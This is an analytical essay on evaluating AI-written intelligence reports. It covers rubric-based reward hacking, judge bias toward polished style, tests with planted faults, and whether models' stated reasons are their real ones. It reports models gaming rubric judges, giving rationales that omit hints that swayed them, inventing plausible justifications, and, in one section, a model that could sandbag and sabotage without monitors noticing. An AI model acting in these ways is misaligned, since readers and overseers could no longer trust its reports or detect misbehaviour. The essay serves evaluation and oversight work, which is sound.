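
When an analyst writes that a source had only second-hand access, the note is some evidence of work, because the analyst normally had to find that out. A language model can write the same sentence in a second, whether or not anything supports it, and can just as easily add likelihood terms, a paragraph on alternatives and a list of indicators. Raters already complained of box-ticking when people wrote the reports, and ticking every box is much weaker evidence of thought when a model writes them.

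A model may write compliant prose because it saw a lot of similar prose in training. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) describes models that sat the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. The examining committee thought the models' style and language were exceptionally good. But none wrote a judgment that was consistent, logically sound and based on the right law, even though they could look up precedents while human candidates had to rely on memory.

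A developer can also put the criteria in the prompt. Ariadne's developers plan to do this because their agent's notes weighed few alternatives and stated few implications. The notes will almost certainly contain more alternatives as a result, but the score won't show whether the agent considered them before reaching its conclusion or added them afterwards. The evaluator can at least remove the criteria from the prompt and compare the results.

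The risk of rewarding form over substance is greatest when rubric scores are the reward in training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them, and the software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This favors anything that raises the score, including mistakes by the judge and tricks the rubric doesn't forbid. The model doesn't have to see the rubric or intend to deceive anyone for this to happen. An evaluator can get a mild version of the same effect without training by generating twenty drafts and keeping the highest-scoring one.

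### When the score becomes the goal

No published study seems to have trained a model on ICD 203 grades, so the evidence comes mostly from medicine and science. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on rubric scores from a single judge, then had a panel of three stronger models check the judge's decisions. At each checkpoint, they counted the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied but all three panel models rejected.

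With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, that share rose during training from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and didn't rise. The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The judge passed a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them, credited the answer with something it didn't state, or accepted a remark on the right topic in place of the specific claim. An ICD 203 judge would make the first mistake if it passed a report on sourcing when the report described its sources but never mentioned their reliability.

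A stronger judge didn't solve the problem, because the rubric had gaps. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent when it didn't. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

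Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubric's weighting explains this. About 90 percent of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 percent was for being correct or leaving something out. They acknowledge that this is a correlation, that their panel consists of models, and that they ran each training setup only once. But the explanation should worry anyone who uses ICD 203, since most of its standards require something to be present.

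*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar split with a different model. Training on medical rubrics raised the model's score on criteria like those used in training from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria kept out of training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the advice to see a doctor.

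Cutting the trained model's answers by 42 percent didn't restore the physicians' score, so length doesn't seem to explain the loss, even though the model wrote four times as much as before training. Grouping the criteria without rewording them, so that an answer had to satisfy every criterion in a group to earn its points, recovered a third of the loss. Much of the loss therefore came from adding up points, which let the model make up for a missed diagnosis with easy advice.

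The researchers could foresee the problem before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a specific item, such as a test or a drug, without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Scores and quality don't always diverge. In the same study, two model judges that saw no rubric nearly always preferred the trained model's creative writing. They disagreed on science, where one almost always preferred the trained model and the other preferred the untrained one 90 percent of the time. A rising total can also hide declines in some components of a rubric score, as Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) found in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*.

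Training a model on a score can also have a different effect from telling it the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues compared how likely their model was to write the same answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. Early in training, the two likelihoods converged. With the weak judge, they stopped converging partway through although the training score kept rising, which suggests the model was getting better at satisfying the judge but no longer at following the rubric.

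### What sways judges and readers

These studies show the effects of training pressure, while others change the text directly and test how a judge responds. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing form against substance. It uses 15 variants of each of 600 research ideas, including plain, long-winded and overconfident versions, a version with a logical flaw, and one that presents the flaw with great confidence.

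Four general-purpose models scored the sounder version higher only 50.4 percent of the time. When a sound idea in plain prose was compared with a weak one in persuasive prose, the sound idea scored higher 55.4 percent of the time. Ties counted as failures, so these results are slightly better than tossing a coin. The models also differed widely. Without any background literature, Qwen3.5-4B favored the sound, plain idea 94 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-8B only 1 percent.

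Automatic reviewers of scientific papers often miss broken logic too. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, made 391 faulty copies of 133 published papers, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause or adding a result that the experiments didn't support. They made another 540 copies with harmless changes, such as British spelling or a different layout. None of the twelve reviewing systems reacted significantly more to the faults than to the harmless changes.

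To check that their method could detect a reaction, they also wrote reviews that mentioned the fault and gave a lower score, and the method clearly detected the difference. However, some of the faults were small enough that a reviewer of a whole paper could reasonably give it the same score. The systems also used older models, such as GPT-4.1. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 of the faulty papers and measured only whether the review mentioned the fault. The best system found 27 percent of the faults, and three others, which ran on a much larger model, found between 15 and 21 percent. In some of its failures, the best system had noted the error in its working log but left it out of its review.

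*ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on analytic reports by either damaging one aspect of a report's logic or changing only its surface. Of the surface changes, extra length swayed judges most often. Added structure and the appearance of more evidence also swayed some judges, while qualifying words had the weakest effect. That is mildly reassuring for ICD 203, since it suggests that likelihood terms alone won't fool a judge very often. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were much harder to mislead about damaged logic than DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI's o3 did relatively badly when the link between evidence and conclusion was missing, perhaps because it supplied the missing step itself.

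Citations can sway a judge that can't check them. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analyzed 12,249 choices between pairs of AI-written answers to scientific questions. When the variety of sources an answer cited rose by one standard deviation, human researchers were 1.8 percentage points more likely to choose it, and four model judges were 5.2 to 7.5 points more likely to. Only the human researchers could open the sources. A larger total number of citations made the researchers 3.5 points less likely to choose an answer.

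These associations suggest that human readers are less easily impressed by citations than model judges are, but answers with varied sources may also be better answers, although the analysis adjusted for length and differences in content. Hou and colleagues also told the judges to disregard length, and at least 97 percent of the judges' decisions stayed the same. Ariadne's similar instruction may have just as little effect.

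### A test that crosses form with substance

An evaluator can run a similar experiment on the scoring sheet itself. It starts with about 20 reports that experts have checked against the sources and found sound. For each one, the evaluator writes three more copies, each with a single planted fault. In a report on whether a government will close a port, these could be:

- A reversed inference: the report mentions that the port authority is still selling berths for next month and treats this as a sign that the port will close.
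- An irrelevant alternative: instead of discussing whether the government is bluffing, the report discusses whether a rival harbor will cut its fees, which could happen whether or not the port closes.
- A missing contrary source: the report leaves out the notice that berths are still on sale, although the writer had it.

The evaluator then writes all four versions in two styles. The compliant style has headings, numbered source notes, phrases like "we judge", and ICD 203's likelihood terms. The plain style gives the same information in ordinary paragraphs, with "two chances in three" instead of "likely", and "a shipping clerk who heard it from a colleague" instead of a formal source description. If the plain version leaves out how the clerk knew, it loses substance as well as form, and the test can no longer separate the two. The compliant and plain versions should be about the same length.

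Someone who won't be scoring the reports should confirm that both styles make the same claims and that each fault is real. Ji and colleagues had people check a sample of their style rewrites and found that about 93 percent kept the original substance, so the evaluator should expect to redo a few. It also helps to include some copies with harmless rewording, as Dycke and Gurevych did, to see how much rewording alone changes the scores.

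This makes 160 texts. Human raters shouldn't read two versions of the same report, because comparing them would reveal the edit. If each rater reads one version of each of the 20 reports, 24 raters can give every text three ratings. A model judge can score all 160 in separate calls. The human raters and the model judge need the sources as well as the text.

Suppose the average totals, out of 24, are:

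| | Compliant | Plain | Value of form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 19 | 13 | 6 |
| Faulty | 17 | 11 | 6 |
| Cost of the fault | 2 | 2 | |

The score gives 6 points for form and 2 for substance. A faulty report in compliant style scores 4 points higher than a sound one in plain style, so ranking reports by total score puts the faulty one first.

Form doesn't necessarily count three times as much as substance in general. The compliant style affects scores on several standards at once, whereas the scoring sheet counts each fault under only one standard, where it can lower the score by at most 3 points. Raters who took off 2 points may well have noticed the fault, so the problem may be how the scores are added up rather than how the raters judged.

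The result is also uncertain. If the number of points the fault takes off varies between reports with a standard deviation of 3, the 95 percent interval for the average deduction across 20 reports runs from about 0.6 to 3.4 points.

### Repeating the test for each standard

The total doesn't show where the 6 points came from. Suppose these figures are for the reversed inference, and the evaluator works out both effects for each standard:

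| Standard | Value of form | Cost of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Uncertainty | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Distinguishing | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Alternatives | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Relevance | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Logic | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Consistency | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Visual | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | 6.0 | 2.0 |

The figures for Logic come from four averages: 2.6 for sound and compliant, 1.8 for sound and plain, 1.2 for faulty and compliant, and 0.4 for faulty and plain. The calculation is the same for every standard:

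form = [(2.6 − 1.8) + (1.2 − 0.4)] / 2 = 0.8

substance = [(2.6 − 1.2) + (1.8 − 0.4)] / 2 = 1.4

Four of the 6 points for form fall under Sourcing, Uncertainty and Distinguishing. Some of that is fair, because ICD 203 requires its own likelihood terms and a plain report doesn't use them. The 0.8 points under Logic are harder to defend, since the argument is the same in both styles. Still, the raters could tell the sound argument from the faulty one, though the total score doesn't show it. On Logic alone, the sound plain report correctly scores higher than the faulty compliant one, by 1.8 to 1.2.

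A reversed inference mainly tests Logic. To test the other standards, the evaluator plants a fault that each one ought to catch:

| Standard | Fault to plant |
|---|---|
| Sourcing | A source note describes second-hand access as direct. |
| Uncertainty | The report calls an event "very likely" when the evidence supports only "likely". |
| Distinguishing | The report presents an assumption as reported information. |
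| Alternatives | The alternative doesn't compete with the main judgment. |
| Relevance | The implications are for a reader with a different decision to make. |
| Consistency | The report claims to repeat an earlier judgment that it has changed. |
| Accuracy | The main judgment sounds firm but is too vague for any event to prove it wrong. |
| Visual | A well-made chart contradicts the text. |

Each fault should lower the score for its own standard much more than the scores for the others. If a misdescribed source slightly lowers the scores for every standard, the raters are probably scoring their general impression. Accuracy has no numerical score, so the evaluator counts how many raters still call the vague judgment unconditioned.

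### Repairing the scoring sheet

Where ICD 203 requires a visible mark, a program can check for it and send the report back if it is missing, without awarding any points. In the example, this would remove the 4 points that form earns under Sourcing, Uncertainty and Distinguishing. Form would still earn 2 points, as many as the fault loses, so the faulty compliant report would tie with the sound plain one. The sheet would therefore also need a minimum Logic score, but that could reject some sound reports for their style, since sound reports written plainly average only 1.8 on Logic.

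If form raises the score for Logic or Alternatives, the criteria need to depend more on content. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes grouping criteria so that an answer earns the group's points only if it meets all of them. It also proposes adding a failure clause, which cancels those points if the answer does something harmful. For Alternatives, a report would earn points only if its alternative conflicts with the main judgment and the sources support what the report says about that alternative. The failure clause could cancel the points if the report omits the best evidence for the alternative.

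In the medical study, the new rubric cut the reward for merely naming an item from 7.3 points to 2.2. Recommending a needless risky test, which previously had no effect on the reward, now lowered it by 5.8 points. A model trained on the new rubric scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, compared with 26.0 for one trained on the old rubric. Both scored below the untrained model's 54.1, so the new rubric only partly fixed the problem. All-or-nothing rules can also make human raters agree less, as they did in the earlier experiments with students.

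Warning the judge about style is easier but helps little. When Ji and colleagues told judges to consider how style might affect them, the sounder version won 55.1 percent of the time, up from 50.4. The figure rose to 75.9 percent when a separate model trained for the task labeled the style of each text before the judge scored it.

A developer who trains on the sheet can also make it harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that such methods leave the rubric's defects in place, and that developers should fix those before training. An evaluator who only grades finished reports can keep a few criteria secret from the people who build the model. After any repair, the evaluator should repeat the test with new reports and new faults, because a sheet adjusted to catch three known faults may catch only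 those.

### In defense of form

Form is also useful, partly because it makes faults easier to find. A reader can look up a numbered source and can more easily challenge an assumption that the report states. Zhao and colleagues define logical quality in these terms, as how well a reader can trace, understand and verify the analysis.

If form has this benefit, the crossed test should show that a fault lowers the score more in a compliant report than in a plain one. In the example, the fault lowers the score by 2 points in both styles, so the headings and notes didn't help the raters. If the faulty compliant reports had scored 14 instead of 17, the drop would have been 5 points in compliant style and 2 in plain style, and the evaluator would have had good reason to keep requiring the format.

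Asking a model for alternatives may also improve its reasoning. The order matters, as it does with a model judge's reasons, so it makes sense to ask for the alternatives before the main judgment, even if the finished report puts that judgment first, as ICD 203 requires.

Human analysts also learn to write to the standard, using ODNI's cards and exemplary products, and this is not considered cheating. An analyst who looks for an alternative only to satisfy a rater may still find a good one. Dismissing the same improvement in a model just because it began with a rubric would be unfair. But an analyst has to do at least some of the thinking to write a convincing paragraph, and a model may not have to.

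### Telling improvement from imitation

The best evidence comes from questions with known answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* happens to include a good example. The researchers trained models in two ways, using rubric scores as the reward or having the model imitate a set of sample answers. They then tested the models on ResearchQA, which scores written answers with rubrics, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers. The table shows the change from the untrained model in points:

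| Training method | Model size | ResearchQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric scores as reward | 4 billion parameters | +11.1 | +3.6 |
| Sample answers | 4 billion parameters | +11.4 | −5.1 |
| Rubric scores as reward | 8 billion parameters | +9.9 | +6.9 |
| Sample answers | 8 billion parameters | +11.5 | −12.0 |

Both methods raised the ResearchQA rubric score by about the same amount, but the models trained on rubric scores got more science questions right and the ones that imitated sample answers got fewer. Imitation may have made the models worse at this type of question without harming their reasoning in general, but either way the rubric score did not reveal the decline. The result also favors rubrics, since training on them can evidently improve more than style.

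An evaluator can test a prompt's effect by giving the same model a set of problems with known answers under three instructions. The first asks only for a report, the second includes all the standards, and the third specifies only the format, with headings, source notes and likelihood terms. If the full standards lead to more correct answers than the format alone, they have improved the analysis. If both raise the score equally over the plain request without changing the number of correct answers, the reports probably only look more compliant.

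The evaluator can also have an editor rewrite all the reports in the same plain style. Raters then check the reports against the sources for faults, without knowing which instruction produced each one. If the reports written to the full standards still contain fewer reversed inferences and missing sources, their advantage can't come from format.

If a developer trained the model on rubric scores, the evaluator needs criteria and a judge that were not used in the training. *Rubric Dropout* tracks the share of criteria that the training judge marks as satisfied but a stronger judge from another model family rejects. If that share grows while the training score rises, at least part of the gain is false. The stronger judge can have the same bias toward polished prose, so people with access to the sources should also check a sample.

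Evidence that people make better decisions with the higher-scoring reports would be even more convincing. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* found no paper that tested whether AI-assisted intelligence makes decisions faster, more accurate or better calibrated. An agency could test this in an exercise by randomly assigning officers reports written with or without the standards and comparing their decisions with the known solution.

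## Testing whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A report can argue well for the right conclusion and still give reasons that had nothing to do with how the model reached that conclusion. Testing the model on problems with known answers doesn't reveal this, because it checks only the conclusion, and a rater can't detect it from the text alone. The evaluator has to change the model's input and check whether its judgment changes as the stated reasons imply.

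### Sound arguments and faithful ones

A sound argument has true evidence that gives good support to its conclusion, while a faithful rationale gives the model's real reasons. Suppose a model has to assess whether a port will close. Its documents include a closure order signed by the interior minister and a newspaper column whose author flatly predicts a closure, and it is the column that sways the model. The report could contain either of these sentences:

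- "The government is likely to close the port, because the interior minister has signed a closure order."
- "The government is likely to close the port, because a newspaper columnist expects it to."

The first rationale is a sound argument but doesn't give the model's real reasons, while the second gives the real reasons but argues poorly. Raters will score the first higher, and under ICD 203 they should. But a developer who trains a model on these scores, or just keeps the highest-scoring draft, favors respectable reasons over real ones, so scores could rise as rationales become less faithful.

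### How close the standards come

The sourcing standard comes closest to requiring the real reasons. ODNI strongly encourages a summary that explains which sources are most important to the key judgments, and the required source notes mark what a judgment "depends on". Read literally, these are claims about what would happen to the judgment without the source. But a rater can check only that the source exists, supports the sentence (the entailment check described earlier), and looks important. All three can be true of a source that had no effect on the model's judgment.

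The distinguishing standard calls for statements like "If the minister has lost control of the port police, a closure is unlikely." Someone could test this claim by telling the model that the minister has lost control and checking whether it lowers its estimate of the likelihood of a closure. A rater with only the text can confirm that the sentence is there and makes sense, but not that the estimate would fall.

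A debater assigned a side at random can still argue well enough to meet the Logic standard. Planting faults in a report shows whether raters notice a broken argument, but it doesn't reveal when an intact argument played no part in reaching the conclusion.

ICD 203 requires analysts to work "with awareness of their own assumptions and reasoning", but that requirement is part of the broad standard of objectivity, which isn't one of the nine standards on ODNI's rubric.

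### Experiments with planted hints

Most of the evidence on faithfulness comes from a kind of experiment that Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted toward the cues, but their step-by-step explanations never mentioned them.

The method works because the researchers control the cue. In the basic version, they ask a question with and without the cue. If the answer switches to the one the cue suggests, they know the cue had an effect, and they then check whether the explanation mentions that effect.

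*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic researchers, applied this to models trained to reason at length by putting six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The unfaithful explanations were longer than the faithful ones, so a long rationale is not a sign that the stated reasons are the real ones. Where training had led models to exploit hints more, they acknowledged doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

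Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The models acknowledged between 39.7 percent (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9 percent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the hints that influenced their answers. They were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to an earlier answer, doing so only 35.5 percent of the time. An intelligence analyst would be doing the same by following last month's assessment and presenting the result as a fresh reading of the evidence.

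These rates depend on how the researcher decides whether a text acknowledges a hint. Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases and got results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The argument has some merit, since no explanation can list every influence, and leaving out a small one makes a rationale incomplete but not false. It is less convincing when the hint changed the answer.

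The hints are also artificial, and newer models may not follow them. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 used such hints substantially less often than earlier models, which made the test less informative. Ignoring a hint shows good judgment about hints, but it isn't evidence that the model's explanations are faithful.

Asking a model about its reasons afterwards doesn't establish whether the reasons it stated were the real ones. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models denied seeing any hint while using it in their answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet checked its own solutions for clearly illogical steps in a new session. It flagged all 13 solutions in which people had confirmed such an error, but it also flagged 40 of the other 56. These flags might help a reviewer decide where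 to look, but they are poor evidence of whether the model had detected an error when it wrote the solution.

An evaluator can adapt the hint test to intelligence reports by adding a sentence to the request, such as "The ambassador expects a closure." If the model's estimates over many runs are higher with the sentence than without it, and the reports never mention the ambassador, their rationales have left out something that influenced the estimates.

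### Hidden reasoning and the finished report

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, often in thousands of words that the user may never see. The rationale in a finished report is a separate text, written for a reader, and it can omit things that appear in that reasoning. Neither text directly records the computation inside the model, so even the earlier reasoning can omit something that influenced the answer.

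Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, measured the gap between the two texts. The study searched each for words related to the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked", in 10,506 cases where a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested:

| Where the words appear | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Hidden reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
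| Neither | 11.8% |

In about a third of the cases, the answer included a mention of the hint. The share with a mention only in the hidden reasoning ranged from 19.6 percent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 percent for Step-3.5-Flash.

Much of this gap probably has causes other than concealment. In most of the cases from the models with the largest gaps, the visible answer was a single letter, so it contained no rationale that could be unfaithful. A word search is also more likely to find a match in a long text than in a short one. And since a case counted whenever the answer matched the hint, some models may have made the same mistake without relying on the hint.

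A model can also mention a hint without admitting that the hint influenced its answer. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the hidden reasoning contained a related word in 97.5 percent of the cases. In Young's other study, a model judge read the full reasoning and found that the models acknowledged the influence of such hints only 53.9 percent of the time. Young cautions that the methods differ too much for a direct comparison. Still, a model can similarly cite a source in a report without revealing how much its judgment depended on that source.

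The most worrying case for intelligence reports is a model inventing a justification. On one medical question, DeepSeek-R1 favored one answer in its hidden reasoning, but the hint pointed to another. The model gave the hint's answer and explained that diabetic patients produce more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to clog a catheter. That explanation appeared nowhere in the hidden reasoning, but it is specific and plausible enough that a rater might well give it full marks for Logic. Young found this pattern by reading roughly 60 cases and doesn't report how common it is.

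An evaluator who can read the hidden reasoning should therefore do so, but can't treat it as the truth about the model. Commercial developers may edit or process it before anyone outside the company sees it. Hidden reasoning may also be getting less useful. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model had lower "monitorability" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that misbehavior was harder to detect by reading the model's reasoning. Astra had more control over what appeared in its reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. It could deliberately do badly on a test without OpenAI's monitors noticing, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected.

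OpenAI found this largely in tests where it told the model to evade the monitors, and it saw no sign of reasoning in code. It also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety rules, but concluded that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's chief scientist as "deeply worried" by the trend. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's architecture alarmed several safety researchers. They worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

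Monitorability is different from faithfulness. A model could write reasoning that reveals a planned sabotage and still misreport why it thinks a port will close. OpenAI's findings show only that Astra's hidden reasoning is a weaker check on its rationales, not that the rationales are unfaithful.

### Citations that come after the answer

An intelligence report's rationale consists largely of citations. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) separates two properties of citations that earlier studies had often confused. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also causally affected the statement. A model that already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany can write the sentence from memory and then cite a retrieved document that agrees. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization,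 and the resulting citation is correct but not faithful.

The test was to copy a few words from a model's answer into another document and have the model answer again. If the model now cited that document, it had probably matched the words rather than used the content. Command R+, a model built for answering from documents, did this in 12 percent of cases when the words were added to a random document. The rate was 57 percent for a relevant document that the model hadn't cited, and 55 percent for one it had cited for something else.

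*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with smaller models and added a control. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words from that answer to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, even though the article about Ledger was still available.

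Planting words in relevant documents that the model hadn't originally cited moved the citation in 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of cases on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and in 2.9 percent on a set based on web pages. These figures don't give the total share of unfaithful citations, because a model can answer from memory without the planted words changing its citation.

Such a test can easily mislead without a control. Khan and Bhuyan planted words in documents that the model had already cited for another sentence, and the model cited those documents again 79 to 90 percent of the time. In the control, without the planted words, the figure was 100 percent, because the researchers had chosen documents that the model was already citing. The high rate with planted words is therefore not by itself evidence of post-rationalization. Anyone who tests a model by changing its input also needs to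 measure what happens without the change.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same base model with rewards for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the base model overall, and one was slightly worse. The study could have missed differences smaller than about 7 percentage points, and it covered only models with 7 billion parameters. Still, it suggests that a model can get better at finding answers without getting better at identifying where they came from.

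### Removing the decisive source

If a report identifies one source as decisive, the judgment ought to weaken when the model doesn't have that source. The evaluator can test this as follows:

1. Give the model a fixed set of documents and turn off its search tools, so that it can't find a missing document elsewhere.
2. Have it write the report, identify a decisive source and a minor one, and record an exact probability in a separate field.
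3. Repeat the request many times with all the documents, to see how much the probability varies.
4. Remove the decisive source and repeat the request as many times. Then restore it and do the same without the minor source.
5. As a control, do the same without a document that has nothing to do with the judgment, since a shorter set of documents may affect the estimate by itself.

The evaluator uses the original report's labels for decisive and minor sources throughout the test. If the AI keeps labeling different sources as decisive in new reports on the same documents, the label already means little.

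Unlike Ariadne's planted-evidence test, this one checks what a report claims about its own sources.

Suppose the report on the port calls the signed closure order decisive and lists the newspaper column as minor background. The average results are:

| Documents | Probability of closure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | |
| Without the closure order ("decisive") | 78% | −2 points |
| Without the column ("minor") | 50% | −30 points |

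With all the documents, the model puts the odds of a closure at 4 to 1. Removing the order lowers them only to about 3.5 to 1, while removing the column makes them even. This suggests that the report reverses the relative importance of the two sources. A reader who learned that the column's author worked for a rival harbor would see no reason to reconsider the estimate, although it depended heavily on that column.

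The evaluator should compare the probabilities rather than the likelihood terms, because a drop from 80 to 78 percent could change "very likely" to "likely", while a drop from 79 to 56 percent would not change the wording.

The result reveals a second problem: the model gave a columnist's opinion far more weight than a signed official order. A rater would have missed this because the report argued from the order, which is the better source. The result doesn't show that the port will stay open or that the written argument is bad, since a signed order is good evidence of a coming closure.

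In an example in *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) gave a small model ten passages, asked whether two film directors shared a nationality, and removed the passages one at a time to measure their influence. The model's citations looked sound, but one cited passage had only a weak influence, while seven uncited ones affected the output. This is thin evidence, because it is a single example and the method labels about half of the passages influential by design. The measure also depends mostly on how much the wording changes, so a rephrased answer counts as influence even if the conclusion stays the same. Tracking the probability of a defined event avoids this problem.

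Removing a whole document doesn't show which part of it mattered. A report might cite a survey for its figures when the model was influenced by the survey's professional tone. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), models trusted sources with plausible descriptions of their methods, and replacing valid statistics with impossible ones hardly changed that trust. Letting the models reason first didn't help. If a report's rationale depends on a number, the evaluator can change only that number in the document and see whether the estimate changes.

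### Variation, overlap and changed questions

A model can give different probabilities for the same documents. Suppose single runs have a standard deviation of 10 points. Two runs will then differ by 28 points or more about one time in twenty, so one run without each source proves little. With 20 runs for each set of documents, the standard error of the difference between two averages is:

√(10²/20 + 10²/20) = 3.2

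The 95 percent interval is the difference plus or minus about 6 points, so removing the order changed the estimate by somewhere between −8 and +4 points, and removing the column changed it by between −36 and −24. The evaluator can't tell whether the order had a small effect or none, but can tell that the column had a much larger one. Looking at the individual runs also helps, because an average of 50 percent could come from a model that always answers about 50 or from one that answers 90 half the time and 10 the other half.

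Overlapping sources are a more serious problem. Suppose the documents also include a news agency story about the signed order. If the evaluator removes only the order or only the story, the remaining document still mentions the signature, so the estimate barely changes. If the estimate falls to 45 percent without both, the minister's signature mattered at least as much as the column, and the report was right to call it decisive.

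Before the test, the evaluator should therefore group documents that carry the same information, then remove each group as a whole. ODNI wants a source summary to mention which sources meaningfully corroborate one another. This can help with the grouping, but the evaluator shouldn't rely on the report being tested to do it. Testing every combination is rarely practical, since ten documents can be combined in 1,023 ways. As in known-answer tests, invented scenarios keep the model from relying on what it learned in training.

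Removing a source can also change which event the model is estimating. If the order is the only document that describes what kind of closure the government plans, a model without it might estimate the chance of any closure, including a single day for repairs. Even if the probability stayed near 80 percent, it would then refer to a different event. The request should therefore define the event, for example as a closure to all ships for at least seven days, beginning this month. If other documents still mention the missing order, the model could also treat its absence as a clue.

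Instead of deleting the order, the evaluator can edit it so that the minister refuses to sign. The question stays the same, but this tests something slightly different, because a refusal is evidence against a closure and could lower the estimate even if the original order had contributed nothing.

Finally, a model may rely on a source when it has it and reach the same conclusion another way when it doesn't. Wallat and colleagues allow for this in their conditions for a faithful citation. A small change after removing the source the report called decisive therefore has several possible explanations even if the report gave its real reasons. A large change after removing a source the report called minor is much harder to reconcile with the stated reasons, provided the control shows little change and the question stayed the same.

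### Do human analysts do any better?

Human analysts rationalize too. Richards Heuer made this point for the CIA's own analysts in the agency's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter that draws on experiments with experts in various fields. According to Intel Today's *Intelligence* (2016), he found that experienced analysts don't fully understand what information they use. A few factors largely determine their judgments, though they think they weigh far more. Extra information generally makes them more confident but not more accurate.

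Heuer drew mostly on general psychology, and he explains in the preface to CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* that he selected the findings that seemed most relevant to intelligence work. Even so, it would be unreasonable to reject a model's report for a failing that the agencies have tolerated in their own reports for decades. If a report lists ten sources in its notes but only two influenced its conclusions, it can give the reader a false impression, whether a person or a model wrote it.

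A stronger version of this defense is that readers don't need the real reasons. A mathematical proof is no worse if its author guessed the theorem in a dream, because anyone can check each step. If an intelligence report sets out its evidence and the evidence supports the judgment, it may not matter how the model reached it.

This is a good defense when someone can check the argument. An official with a week to consider sanctions on a bank can have a specialist read the cited documents and decide whether the argument holds. The specialist also needs the documents that the report didn't cite, in case it left out contrary evidence. If the argument passes that review, the official can rely on it regardless of what led the model to its conclusion.

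The defense is much weaker when the reader has no time or no access to the sources. Suppose a model recommends that a navy board a ship, and a commander has ten minutes to decide. The commander can't verify the argument, so he or she relies on the stated reasons to understand how the model reached its judgment and what could overturn it. If the commander then learns that the cited satellite image shows a different ship, he or she has to decide at once whether the recommendation still stands. If the stated reasons aren't the model's real ones, the commander may call off a justified boarding or go ahead with one whose real basis no longer holds.

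ODNI's sourcing rules let an agency send out a product without full sourcing in a crisis, or in time-sensitive or unit-level military operations, if providing full sourcing first isn't feasible. The agency then has up to 30 days to reissue the product with the sources. The exception is sensible, but it means the readers who depend most on the stated reasons may be the least able to check them.

An evaluator can remove a document and have a model write the same assessment again twenty times, which wouldn't work with a human analyst who remembers the document. The evaluator can run this removal test in advance on exercises that resemble the urgent cases, although a good result doesn't guarantee that the next rationale will be faithful. If the system is fast enough, it can also rerun the actual recommendation, leaving out one main source each time, and show the commander the results. The commander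 would then know which report to confirm by radio before sending a boarding party.

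## Deciding what a grade may be used for

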